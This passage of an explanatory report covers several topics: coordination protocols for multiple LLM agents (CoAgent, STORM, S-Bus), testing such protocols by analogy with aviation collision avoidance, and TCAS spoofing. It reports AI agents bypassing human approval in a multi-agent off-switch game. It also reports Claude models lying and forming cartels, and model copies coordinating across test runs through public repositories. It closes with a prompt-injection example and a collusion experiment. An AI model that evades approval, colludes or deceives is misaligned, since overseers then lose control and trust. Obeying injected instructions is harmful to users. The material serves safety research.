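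| Rule | Change | Do agents need to coordinate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The balance never falls below zero | Add money | No |
| The balance never falls below zero | Spend money | Yes |
| Every ticket number is unique | Claim a particular number | Yes |
| Every ticket number is unique | Take any number from the agent's own range | No |
| Every task belongs to an existing project | Add a task | No |
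| Every task belongs to an existing project | Delete a project but not its tasks | Yes |
| The system always has at least one administrator | Remove an administrator | Yes |

A designer can rule out some collisions by changing what agents are allowed to do. For example, an agent that needs a ticket number can usually take any unused one, so giving each agent a separate range prevents duplicates without hindering its work. Bailis and colleagues applied the test to a standard database benchmark that imitates a wholesaler's orders, and found that 10 of its 12 invariants needed no coordination. Their prototype handled 12.7 million new orders a second on 200 servers, 25 times the best earlier result.

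The method protects only the invariants that someone has written down. It can also be hard to tell whether a given combination passes. Bailis and colleagues classified common cases by hand, because no algorithm can decide the question for arbitrary programs. *Interactive Checks for Coordination Avoidance*, by Whittaker and Hellerstein, addresses the problem of determining whether a combination passes.

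### Locks and version checks

When changes aren't invariant confluent, databases usually rely on locks or optimistic checks. With locks, an agent reserves each item before reading or changing it and keeps the reservation until it finishes. The agent that wants to spend $70 waits, sees $40 left, and gives up.

With optimistic checks, agents don't wait for each other. When an agent finishes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has changed since, much as the drone index checks version numbers. If so, the system discards the agent's work and the agent starts again. Here the $70 purchase fails at this final check because the balance has changed.

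Both methods aim for serializability, which means the result is the same as if the agents had run one at a time in some order. Nobody has to list the invariants, as long as each agent would have preserved them when working alone. But agents wait or retry more often than necessary. For example, two agents adding to the same bug list would count as a conflict.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why these methods suit LLM agents badly. A database transaction often takes milliseconds, while an agent may work for minutes or hours. If it holds locks that whole time, other agents can't do much. Agents also read widely, such as when they search a whole repository, so they lock many things they will never change. Two agents deadlock if each holds a read lock on something the other wants to change.

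Optimistic checks avoid the waiting, but a failed check discards everything the agent has worked out, and the model has to generate all of it again. The standard method also keeps changes in a private buffer until the check succeeds. An agent repairing a live system can't work that way because it has to see the effect of a change before deciding what to do next.

### A collision in which neither agent errs

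Lyu and colleagues recorded such a collision on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version. One agent had to find and repair every affected service, while another had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, using whatever version that service was running.

| Time | Repair agent | Trial-copy agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
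| 0 s | Lists the services and finds three on the bad version | |
| 4.5 s | | Reads the service's current version, which is the bad one |
| 6.1 s | | Creates the trial copy on that version |
| 8.2 s | Repairs the three services on its list | |

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still on the bad version and was due to receive customers at the next release. This error happened only because the two tasks overlapped. If the repair had finished before the copying began, the other agent would have copied a repaired service, and if the copy had been finished first, the repair agent would have found and fixed it too.

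The fault came from what the agents read. They never changed the same object, so telling each to keep to its own files would not have helped. This is a weakness of having agents stay in files they wrote themselves, as Anthropic's game-building agents did.

### Telling the agent what changed

CoAgent, which Lyu and colleagues built, coordinates agents without making them wait or start over. It sits between the agents and their tools, and assigns the agents an order before work begins. Every tool declares what it reads and changes. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent the new value. That agent's language model decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work.

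In the Kubernetes case, the trial-copy agent received a notice that the version had changed. It corrected the copy with one command and kept the rest of its work. The two tasks took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents ran one after the other, 53.1 with locks and 63.7 with optimistic checks.

Changes can also arrive in the wrong order. CoAgent then undoes them and reapplies them in the right order, without needing a decision from the model. Each tool prepares to undo its change before making it. For instance, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy.

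Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials per pair and method. Speed and tokens are relative to running the agents one at a time:

| Method | Speed | Tokens | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locks | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic checks with restart | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
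| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | An agent misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

The researchers designed every pair to collide, so the 13% doesn't measure how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary work. The comparison between methods is more informative, because every method was tested on the same collisions.

CoAgent's proof of serializability assumes, among other things, that a notified agent correctly judges what to repair. That assumption failed in 5% of trials. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the one for robots, whose filter works however badly the planner performs. The tests used a budget model, and a stronger one would probably misjudge fewer notices.

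The other demanding assumption is that agents act only through tools that declare their effects. Many agents work through a command line, where a single command can change almost anything. CoAgent therefore includes a separate agent that builds such tools on request and may inspect the system but not change it. Over 71 repair tasks, it built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, and it found a way to undo the changes from all 12. Agents with these tools completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a plain command line.

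### Checking every edit

STORM, a system for coding agents described in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), checks each edit instead of the whole task, so less work is lost when a check fails. Every file has a version number that goes up by one with each change, and an agent that reads the file also receives its number. When the agent tries to save an edit, STORM compares the numbers of all the files the agent has read with the current ones, and rejects the edit if any of them has changed.

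The rejection includes the file's current text, the differences since the agent last read it, and a list of any other out-of-date files. The agent can then revise one edit while it still has the problem in its context. It also gets a short reservation on the file, because two agents could otherwise keep invalidating each other's edits.

Liu and colleagues compared STORM with the common practice of giving each agent a separate copy of the code and merging the copies at the end. On Commit0-Lite, a test in which agents fill in missing code in 16 software projects, they measured the average pass rate per project and the share of all tests passed:

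| Model | Single agent | Separate copies | STORM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% / 21% | 64% / 25% | 83% / 46% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75% / 34% | 57% / 17% | 71% / 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% / 27% | 44% / 19% | 63% / 32% |

STORM did better than separate copies with every model and on both measures. Compared with a single agent, it passed more tests in total, mostly because of gains on large projects, but its average per project was slightly lower with two of the three models. Some of the gain may come from extra work, since up to four agents and a manager had more steps in total than the single agent.

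Instructions alone did little. Liu and colleagues told Sonnet agents in a shared workspace to keep to their own files but did not enforce the rule. The agents often broke it and overwrote one another's work, and the average was 65%.

In these experiments, a manager agent divided up the tasks and approved the results, so STORM did not test independently deployed agents. But the version check doesn't need a manager. A code host could run it for agents from any number of companies, if the agents' software reported what they had read.

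### What did the agent read?

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), by the same researcher as the anomaly study, describes a server designed to determine this without the agents' help. The server holds shared documents and logs every request to read one. When an agent submits a change, the server uses the log to check whether any document the agent fetched has changed since.

Without such a check, four agents writing to one shared entry silently overwrote each other's work in 20 of 20 trials. In another test, groups of four agents designed data systems, with each agent writing one part and reading the others. With the check off, 590 of 639 changes relied on an outdated version of another part, compared with 0 of 638 with it on, because the server rejected such changes and the agents tried again.

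The log doesn't record everything an agent uses. When agents referred to a document, they had fetched it in the same step only 26% of the time, and otherwise worked from what was already in their context. Keeping the log for a whole session raised the share to nearly 100%, but that figure relies on agents' own reports of which documents they had used, and those reports were often wrong. An agent can also learn something from a user or another agent without fetching it, so the server has no record to check.

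### How common and how costly are these collisions?

In the anomaly study, Khan defines four kinds of collision precisely enough for a program to find them in a log. An agent may act on data that has since changed, call a tool removed after the agent made its plan, or build on work that another agent later withdraws. Its actions may also take effect in the wrong order. Machine-checked proofs show that the detection programs match their formal specifications.

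Stale data appeared in 90 of 100 sessions where agents shared an editable workspace and in none of 500 where they didn't. It was also absent from 600 public logs of multi-agent systems, but few of those logs contained the kind of sharing that makes it possible. The danger therefore seems to depend heavily on how a system is built. It also extends beyond experiments, since Khan reproduced a lost update in DeerFlow, an agent application from ByteDance.

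Stale data doesn't always affect what an agent decides. Khan gave agents the up-to-date value and tested whether their decisions changed. The decision changed in all 43 cases for an agent reviewing a document, in 18 of 33 for an agent resolving support tickets, and in none of 100 for an agent writing its own text. A check that stops every agent with stale data would interrupt the writing agent for no benefit.

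Actions can take effect in the wrong order even with one agent. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, starts all the tool calls from one model response at the same time. Khan asked GPT-4o mini to set up a database in five steps, ending with sending it live traffic. The steps finished out of order in 22 of 30 runs, and in some the traffic started before the database existed. The delays were simulated, but the framework and the model's calls were real. The conversation log still listed the results in the right order, so a developer couldn't have spotted the error by reading it. Running the calls one at a time fixed the problem.

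Khan reports much lower costs than Lyu and colleagues. Optimistic checks increased token use by about 8% on one workload and by no clearly measurable amount on most others. With locks, a session cost at most 1.6 times as much as an uncoordinated one with GPT-4o, and at most 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate test with more conflicts, each failed check led to about one repeated generation, so if one attempt in ten failed, token use rose by about 11%.

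The two studies are compatible, because expected waste is the chance of a conflict multiplied by the work lost when one occurs. Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that nearly always conflicted, and each restart discarded a whole task, whereas Khan's agents lost one short step per conflict. An ordinary version check is probably good enough for an agent that submits its work every few seconds, but one that works for an hour before submitting needs something like CoAgent or more frequent checks.

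### Conflicts of meaning

Version checks can preserve agents' edits and still leave a text that contradicts itself. In another S-Bus experiment, four agents wrote to one shared text, such as a plan for an investment portfolio. The final text contradicted itself in all 90 trials with the check on and in 77 of 90 with it off. The check had preserved more of the agents' edits, including one that set the share of equities at 65% and another at 60%. The exact rates are uncertain because an older model, GPT-4o mini, judged the texts, and nobody compared its judgments with a person's. When each agent had its own part to write, the results were coherent in all 600 trials, with or without the check.

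STORM asks agents to leave comments in the code explaining what each block is for, so that the next agent can notice a conflict of purpose. This may help, but it doesn't rule out such conflicts.

Where possible, it is more reliable to turn a promise into a record that a program can check. Suppose two sales agents each promise customers delivery from a stock of 100 units. No host can add up promises written in emails. But if every promise has to go through a form that reserves a number of units, the host can treat the stock as a budget and give each agent an allowance. This doesn't work for a promise to keep a product simple, because there is no quantity to reserve.

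### Acts that can't be undone

CoAgent can restore a deleted database, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so it holds such actions back until every agent earlier in the order has finished. This is safe with respect to those agents, but one slow agent can delay a payment for hours. In Khan's model, too, a payment or email takes effect as soon as the agent sends it, and cancelling the rest of the agent's work doesn't undo it.

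Allowances work better here because they prevent the collision instead of repairing it. An agent that stays within its $50 can pay at once without the risk that the other agent's spending will put the payment over budget, though it may still buy the wrong thing.

### Resources that no platform controls

All these systems protect a resource by controlling access to it, so they can't protect against changes that bypass them. CoAgent doesn't detect changes a person makes to the cluster by hand, and S-Bus can't reject a change to a document stored elsewhere.

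Even without a host, either bookseller on Amazon could have kept the price from reaching $23 million by giving their program a ceiling of, say, $500. A limit on a seller's own price is invariant confluent, so the program could have checked it alone. But someone would have had to think of the limit and choose the number.

By contrast, a rule that at least one copy must cost under $100 needs coordination, for the same reason as the rule about keeping one administrator. Each program could check that the other's copy was still under $100, then raise its own price, leaving neither copy under $100. Amazon could refuse the second increase if both sellers used its site, but nobody could refuse it if they sold through separate shops.

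## How could a protocol for AI agents be tested before it is relied on?

A budget allowance needs little testing, because arithmetic shows that agents that stay within their allowances can't overspend as a group. But designers can't calculate whether an agent will pause when the protocol requires it, or whether the pause will help. Aviation engineers had the same difficulty with pilots. They test collision-avoidance equipment in simulated encounters first, and keep testing it for as long as it is in use.

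### Simulated encounters based on real traffic

Engineers generate test encounters from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when close together. According to Katz and colleagues, the models behind ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

These models usually have two parts. The first gives the probability of each starting situation, and the second gives the probability of each aircraft's next movement, given its current one. Both must preserve the links between variables. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would produce encounters that rarely happen. A computer can then draw as many new encounters as the engineers want.

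The engineers calculate the risk ratio by running the encounters with and without the avoidance system and counting the near-collisions. A program needs only the aircraft's positions, not their shapes, to detect these. Fewer than one near-collision in ten would be an actual collision, so there are at least ten times as many events to count as there would be with collisions alone.

A system could achieve a low risk ratio by ordering a manoeuvre whenever another aircraft appeared, so evaluators also count alerts in safe encounters, reversals, and advisories that send one aircraft through the other's altitude. Tests of AI agents likewise need to measure both the risk of collision and the disruption caused by avoiding it. Nikolaev's system for coding agents had a risk ratio of about 65%, but it made an agent wait in nearly every run.

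### Searching for failures

Random encounters may never include one that exposes a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that searches for failures directly. It controls the chance events in a simulation, such as how pilots fly when they have no advisory, and learns which ones lead to failures. It favours likely sequences of events that bring the aircraft close together. If it ignored likelihood, it would mostly find cases where a pilot swerves into another aircraft at the last moment, which no system could prevent.

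The program doesn't need information about how the avoidance system works, so the method is suitable for language models. Researchers have since applied it to them.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X with a program designed to find failures. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. Because the program was searching for failures, these figures are not failure rates, and many of the near-collisions required very unusual flying. The simulated pilots always obeyed the system after a short delay, whereas real crews in the European radar study often didn't.

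The most instructive failure involved three aircraft and could not have been found in a test with two. Coordination messages pass between pairs, so an aircraft can receive "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from another. Normally it stays level while the other two go around it. In some of the searches, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, got the same instruction and kept getting closer to each other. The development teams already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

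### From simulation to ordinary flights

Engineers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, alternating between simulating the system and adjusting it. The team also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft. That number is far too small to measure a small risk, but the flights let engineers check their simulations against reality and hear what pilots thought of the alerts.

Airline pilots then used the system in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months, a separate period from the nine months of radar data. This trial led to changes in the traffic advisories and in how the system tracks other aircraft.

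Testing continues after deployment. TCAS and ACAS X units broadcast a report of every resolution advisory, and regulators, operators and researchers collect these reports to look for faults in equipment, procedures or training. Reports from TCAS showed where its logic fitted the airspace badly, which helped the designers of ACAS X reduce unnecessary alerts.

### How many clean encounters are enough?

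Suppose a protocol fails in a proportion *p* of encounters, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of *n* clean encounters in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

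| Clean trials in a row | Example | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Li and Zhou's simulated robots, with a program checking the language models' moves | 10% |
| 140 | Forced collisions that outdoor drones avoided | 2% |
| 3,000 | | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | | 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure during testing raises the number of encounters needed for the last row from about 30,000 to about 47,000. Even 1 in 10,000 is a lenient target, because a code host that handled a million encounters between agents a day could meet it and still have 100 failures a day.

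For aircraft, 30,000 simulated encounters is a small test, and Asmar ran 1.33 million. Tests with language models take much longer. Anthropic's episodes with three agents on one server lasted up to four hours each, so running 30,000 of them one after another could take 120,000 hours, or nearly 14 years. Running them in parallel would take less time but would not reduce the cost.

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated meetings needed by making conflicts more common than in reality, then correcting the result. Suppose one real meeting in 1,000 involves a conflict, and a tester simulates 10,000 meetings, half of them with conflicts. Conflicts are then 500 times too common. If ten of them end in failure, the estimated real rate is 10 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 500, or two failures per million meetings. At that rate, a tester who simulated 10,000 ordinary meetings would have only a 2% chance of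 seeing any failure.

However, the estimate assumes that the other 5,000 simulated meetings were harmless. Even if none of them produces a failure, the 3/*n* rule excludes only failure rates above 600 per million, which is 300 times the estimate. Testers therefore need other evidence that those meetings are safe, such as a record showing that the agents shared no files, money or bookings.

### Why copies of one model may not give independent trials

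Trials that use copies of one model can still be independent if each trial uses a new scenario. TCAS units all follow the same logic too, and engineers get independent trials by drawing a new encounter each time. Reusing scenarios can make trials dependent. If testers run 300 scenarios 100 times each, but copies of the model always react to a scenario in the same way, only 300 of the 30,000 trials are independent, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, not 0.01%. Random variation in the model's answers makes repeated runs more informative, so the correct bound is probably between the two.

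Failures with a shared trigger are harder to catch in testing. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that something in an environment used by many agents, such as a company's code repository, could make them all misbehave at once. Suppose copies of a model have 10,000 meetings a day and fail in 1 in 10,000 on average. That average could come from about one failure a day, or from one day every 27 years on which every meeting fails. A test of 30,000 meetings over three ordinary days would probably detect the first pattern and almost certainly miss the second.

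Agents in different trials may also contact each other. Anderson describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. Some used accounts that other agents had created. Such runs aren't independent, even if there are many of them, so testers need to isolate each one and check that the isolation worked.

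### Why testing agents one at a time isn't enough

Even perfect tests of each agent alone can fail to predict how the agents will behave as a group. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove this for corrigibility in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, where a corrigible agent is one that prefers waiting for human approval to acting at once or switching itself off.

In the single-agent version, an action has a value *u* that the agent doesn't know. Acting yields *u*, and switching off yields 0. If the agent waits, a person who knows *u* approves the action with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*u*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means that the person makes more random mistakes. Waiting helps because the person usually blocks harmful actions, but it has a cost because they sometimes block good ones. If the agent's belief about *u* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the agent waits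 when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² ÷ 2*β*

The agent therefore asks when it is unsure and acts when it is confident. When *σ* and *β* are both 1, it waits if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, under one marketing manager. Each can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so the total value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. The first agent then expects these results:

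| First agent's choice | Second agent scraps its campaign | Second agent waits | Second agent launches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Wait | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Scrap | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

Without the second campaign, the first agent prefers to wait, so it passes the individual test. The second agent passes too. But the first does better by launching whether the second waits or launches. If the first launches, the second also does better by launching (0.10 versus 0.03). Both launching is the only outcome in which neither agent would gain by switching.

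If the agent waits, the manager can choose to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Launching removes that option. This is a reason to launch only because the manager can make mistakes. If the manager always chose correctly, waiting would never be worse than launching.

The result doesn't depend on the small margins in the example. Under the paper's formulas, both agents launching would still be a stable outcome if they expected 0.35 and −0.35, which are well inside the range where each would wait if alone. The result occurs because each agent thinks badly of the other's campaign.

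The proof assumes that the agents choose at the same time without communicating, know each other's beliefs, and share one overseer and one actual payoff. Independently deployed agents have different users, which Agrawal and colleagues expect to make the problem worse, while communication could help or hurt. Their result shows that individual tests can mislead, but they didn't test language models, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

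Individual tests are enough if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, any number of individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group. However, even a small interaction between the actions can break this guarantee. If running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign will launch when the other does, because 0.55 is above the threshold of 0.5.

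### When separate proofs do combine

The individual test shows that an agent waits if every other agent is off. Nothing guarantees that the others will be off, so the test doesn't show how the group will behave. Computer scientists avoid this problem with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove a guarantee for each part of a system under stated assumptions about the other parts. The guarantees hold for the whole system if the parts are shown to satisfy one another's assumptions.

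The budget allowances are the simplest case, because each agent's guarantee does not depend on the other agent. The robots' safety filters also combine, but each robot's half of the rule relies on its neighbour applying the other half.

Agents' guarantees can even depend on each other. Suppose two agents edit a data file, and the software around each guarantees that its agent's next change will keep the file valid, provided that the file has been valid so far. If the file starts out valid and the host accepts one change at a time, the file stays valid. Neither agent can make the first change that breaks it, because the file would have been valid until then and that agent's guarantee would apply.

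Nobody can currently prove such a guarantee about a large language model's decisions, but an ordinary program can provide one by checking each change before saving it. Testers then have less to examine.

The method also requires a complete description of what counts as success, and ordinary tasks often lack one. In an experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents tried to schedule a meeting with one agent that replied promptly but kept making excuses. The meeting often slipped past the requested week because the task didn't specify how many people were enough or who could postpone. A proof about lost messages and crashed machines would not cover an agent that makes plausible excuses. A rule that the host books the best available slot on Thursday, regardless of who has replied, would work for any excuse.

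### What an encounter model for AI agents would need

Testing a protocol first requires logs of ordinary encounters between agents, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. In aviation, radar records safe flights as well as dangerous ones. Reid and colleagues report that data on agent failures is scarce, because public databases mostly capture harms that have already become public, and companies worry about their reputations. A code host could provide some of the missing data by recording which agents worked on the same files, what each had read, and which changes the host refused. The host would also need to know roughly what users had asked the agents to do, which companies may not want to share. Aviation engineers rely on expert judgement when they lack data on a new type of aircraft, and people building early models of agent encounters would have to do the same.

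These logs would supply the starting situations. Testers could then run the actual agents from those situations instead of simulating their behaviour with a statistical model. This is more realistic, but the result applies only to the versions of the AI models tested.

Testers also need a definition of a near-miss that a program can apply. They could count any change that would have broken an invariant if the host hadn't refused it, such as a second booking for the same room. This definition works for files, rooms and budgets but not for contradictory promises. Aviation researchers have measured how often near-collisions would cause real harm, but nobody has yet done this for near-misses between agents.

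The tests should include agents from different developers. Ten models can form 55 pairs, including each model paired with a copy of itself, so 30,000 clean encounters per pair would require 1.65 million encounters in total. The same models can form 220 groups of three, again including copies. Testers would have to concentrate on the combinations that meet most often or would do the most damage.

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations with a common agreement test their agents together in a shared environment. An organisation that doesn't know whose agents it will meet can build stand-ins, possibly from copies of its own agent, but Reid and colleagues consider this less valid than joint testing. For example, tests with copies would probably have missed the clash between the two driving models in Hammond and colleagues' work.

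Finally, each model update calls for new tests, because a protocol tested with one version might work better or worse with the next. Anderson gives the example of Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition in which Claude models lied and formed cartels. Anthropic traced this behaviour to particular kinds of training, and it disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8.

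Stress testing can make the repeat tests more efficient. Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 encounters for near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They found them in ten encounters, all rare in actual operations. Testers could similarly compare a new language model with its predecessor and search only for new failures. But an organisation's results can go out of date even when it has changed nothing, because other companies update their agents. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of rivals and, six months later, competes with dozens.

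### What testers can use now

A protocol could be tested on existing benchmarks, which supply tasks and ways to score them. MAMUBench covers shared resources with several users, and DPBench covers deadlock. Reid and colleagues also cite GovSim, in which groups of language models share a fishery or pasture and usually exhaust it quickly when given neutral instructions. In CalBench, agents have to coordinate without revealing private information.

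Most such benchmarks, like stress tests, are better for comparing protocols than for estimating how often agents will clash in ordinary use. AI companies publish few results from multi-agent tests. Anderson found that Vending Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation, apart from some basic tests for Opus 5, in the system cards (safety documents) that companies publish with new models.

The Australian report proposes a testing procedure but provides no data. It recommends starting in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as the controls prove reliable. Testers should introduce faults, such as delayed replies, missing agents and contradictory tool outputs, and check whether the system contains or amplifies them. Reid and colleagues also suggest inserting known errors into the queue of actions awaiting human approval, to measure how many the reviewers catch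 at their normal workload. They acknowledge that standards for testing whole systems of agents don't yet exist.

Between the sandbox and full use, a code host could run the protocol silently. The host would record each pause the protocol would have ordered and compare these with the conflicts that occurred. This would show how often the protocol raises false alarms or misses conflicts in real traffic, but not whether agents obey it. To learn that, the host would have to enforce the protocol on a few unimportant files first and log every pause, refusal and override, much as aircraft report every advisory.

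## What if a participant lies, is hijacked or uses the channel to collude?

Encounter models describe how real aircraft fly, so testing TCAS against them doesn't show how it reacts to an aircraft that doesn't exist. TCAS can't check who sent a transponder reply. If the reply has the right format and timing, TCAS treats it as coming from an aircraft. If that aircraft seems to be on a collision course, TCAS issues an advisory that the pilots have to follow.

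### Forged aircraft

*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the first working attacks of this kind. In a laboratory, the attacks made certified TCAS equipment display aircraft that did not exist and issue advisories to avoid them. Other researchers had long suspected this was possible, but their earlier attempts failed because TCAS calculates another aircraft's distance from the time its reply takes to arrive. In one attempt, the forged reply was so slow that the false aircraft would have seemed about 900 kilometres away.

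The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, responded in January 2025 with an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. It classifies the main flaw as reliance on untrusted inputs and lists no remedy for it. CISA considered attacks unlikely outside a laboratory because they require very specific conditions. A second flaw could let an attacker turn off resolution advisories, but operators can fix it by upgrading to ACAS X or a newer transponder.

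Digital signatures would be hard to add to TCAS. Its units exchange transponder messages of 56 or 112 bits, while a typical signature on a car's message takes 512 bits. TCAS also has to avoid aircraft with older transponders, which couldn't sign their messages.

### The false alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after the advisory, crews approaching Reagan National Airport received warnings about an aircraft that none of them could see and that did not appear on controllers' radar. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from public flight data and radio recordings. Over about three hours, eight aircraft received resolution advisories and three of them broke off their landings. Some crews were only about 1,200 feet up when they received a TCAS instruction to descend.

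At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Secret Service and the Navy for testing counter-drone equipment on TCAS's frequencies, despite a warning from the FAA. FlightGlobal reports that the acting head of the FAA confirmed his account. In an April letter citing an FAA briefing, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) wrote that the FAA had traced the alerts to a Secret Service system it had approved for use within certain frequency limits. According to the letter, the Secret Service operated the system outside those limits and didn't notify the FAA.

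The Secret Service disputed part of this, saying it tested no drone system in the region that day, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). Its statement contradicts the account that the acting head of the FAA confirmed, but not the findings in the letter, because the system could have been responding to a suspected drone rather than being tested.

Longo, Ratto and colleagues concluded that the data fit a transmitter on the ground imitating an aircraft, which is consistent with the counter-drone explanation. They called the events a cyberattack, but the flight data can't show whether anyone meant to trigger the alerts. When they wrote, neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board had published a report.

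TCAS advisories have had priority since the Überlingen collision, which makes false ones more dangerous because pilots must follow them too. A stop signal that overrides an AI agent's user would have the same weakness. TCAS limits the damage by controlling only vertical speed for a short time.

The reports that aircraft broadcast during an advisory can also help investigators. They include the rough direction and distance of the supposed threat, and Longo, Ratto and colleagues used them to narrow the transmitter's location to about 4.3 square kilometres. But someone has to be monitoring for such attacks, and *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, found that the FAA couldn't detect all such radio threats in real time and hadn't finished assessing the risks of forged and jammed signals.

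### What a signature proves

Cars sign their messages to protect against forgery. A recognised authority gives each car a supply of credentials. The car signs every message with a secret key, and receivers use the matching credential to check that the message came from an authorised sender and that nobody has altered it.

If a car used a single permanent credential, anyone with a few radio receivers could track it. The credentials therefore contain pseudonyms and expire quickly. In the American design, a car has about 20 valid credentials each week and switches to a different one roughly every five minutes.

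A credential proves who sent a message, at least to the authority that can identify the pseudonym's holder, but not that the message is true. A car will correctly sign a false position if its satellite receiver is faulty or its owner has tampered with its software. The Secret Service's system had official approval, so checking only whether a sender was authorised might not have prevented the false alerts.

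Receivers check whether messages are plausible, which engineers call misbehaviour detection. If a car reports a speed of 30 metres per second but its reported position moves 90 metres in one second, at least one report is wrong. A receiver can also compare a reported position with its own radar data. It sends suspicious messages to a misbehaviour authority, which looks for other evidence because the receiver could be lying too.

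If the authority decides that a car is at fault, it can stop issuing the car new credentials or put its existing ones on a revocation list so that other vehicles ignore them. In the American design, several organisations each hold part of the information that links a car's pseudonyms, so no single organisation can track a driver. Revocation takes time, so it mainly protects drivers who meet the car later.

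Pseudonyms also let a dishonest car use its 20 credentials to pose as 20 cars and invent a traffic jam, with each false car seeming to confirm the others. This would be even easier with AI agents, because an operator can start 20 real ones in seconds. A host that tallies votes or complaints should therefore count each operator once, however many agents it runs.

A host can do some plausibility checks more reliably than a car can. If an agent claims to be editing a file, the host can check its own records, but it has no way to check a claim that a user's deadline is tonight.

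### When a message is also an instruction

A false position report can mislead a car but can't change its destination. A message to an LLM agent can also act as an instruction, because the agent receives both its user's orders and other agents' messages as text. In prompt injection, text from someone without authority makes an agent do something its user didn't ask for. For example, a notice about a shared file might include an instruction for every other agent to delete its copy.

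A signature doesn't guarantee that a message is safe, because an authorised sender may have been hijacked. An agent that has read a malicious web page could pass on the page's instructions under a valid credential. Anderson cites work from 2024 on prompt injections that spread this way from agent to agent. Anderson also cites a 2026 study which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit, but suggests that realistic spread may just be hard to simulate.

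A TCAS unit that receives a restriction message such as "Do not climb" can use it only to rule out upward advisories. A protocol for AI agents could work similarly if an ordinary program read the messages and enforced any pause. The language model would receive only the fact that a file is in use until 14:05, with none of the sender's own words.

Some useful information, such as how a change will affect other agents' code, is hard to express in fixed fields. Designers could offer a menu of standard effects, including "adds a required input" and "removes a function". This would omit details that sometimes matter, but allowing free text would again expose agents to injected instructions.

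### Can an agent work out who is lying?

Anthropic tested how well Claude models cope with a dishonest source. In each episode, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions, and nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

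As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. If the choice was always between two routes, 62% is not much better than guessing. Newer models generally did better, so this weakness may shrink.

The test favoured the agent in two ways. First, the scouts' reports overlapped, which exposed the lies. When two scouts disagree, the agent knows only that one is wrong and needs a third report to suggest which. An agent that hears from one stranger about the stranger's own plans has nothing to compare them with. Second, the liar kept the same identity for the whole episode. A liar that could return under a new name would be harder to learn about.

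Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that making agents more suspicious wouldn't solve the problem. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, and the facts favouring the better one were scattered among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. To do well, agents had to share what only they knew and believe a lone dissenter. An agent trained to distrust any report that contradicts the majority would catch more liars but do worse on tasks like this one.

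### Prices without a conversation

Agents can still cause harm by using honest, well-protected messages to collude. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In such games, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost.

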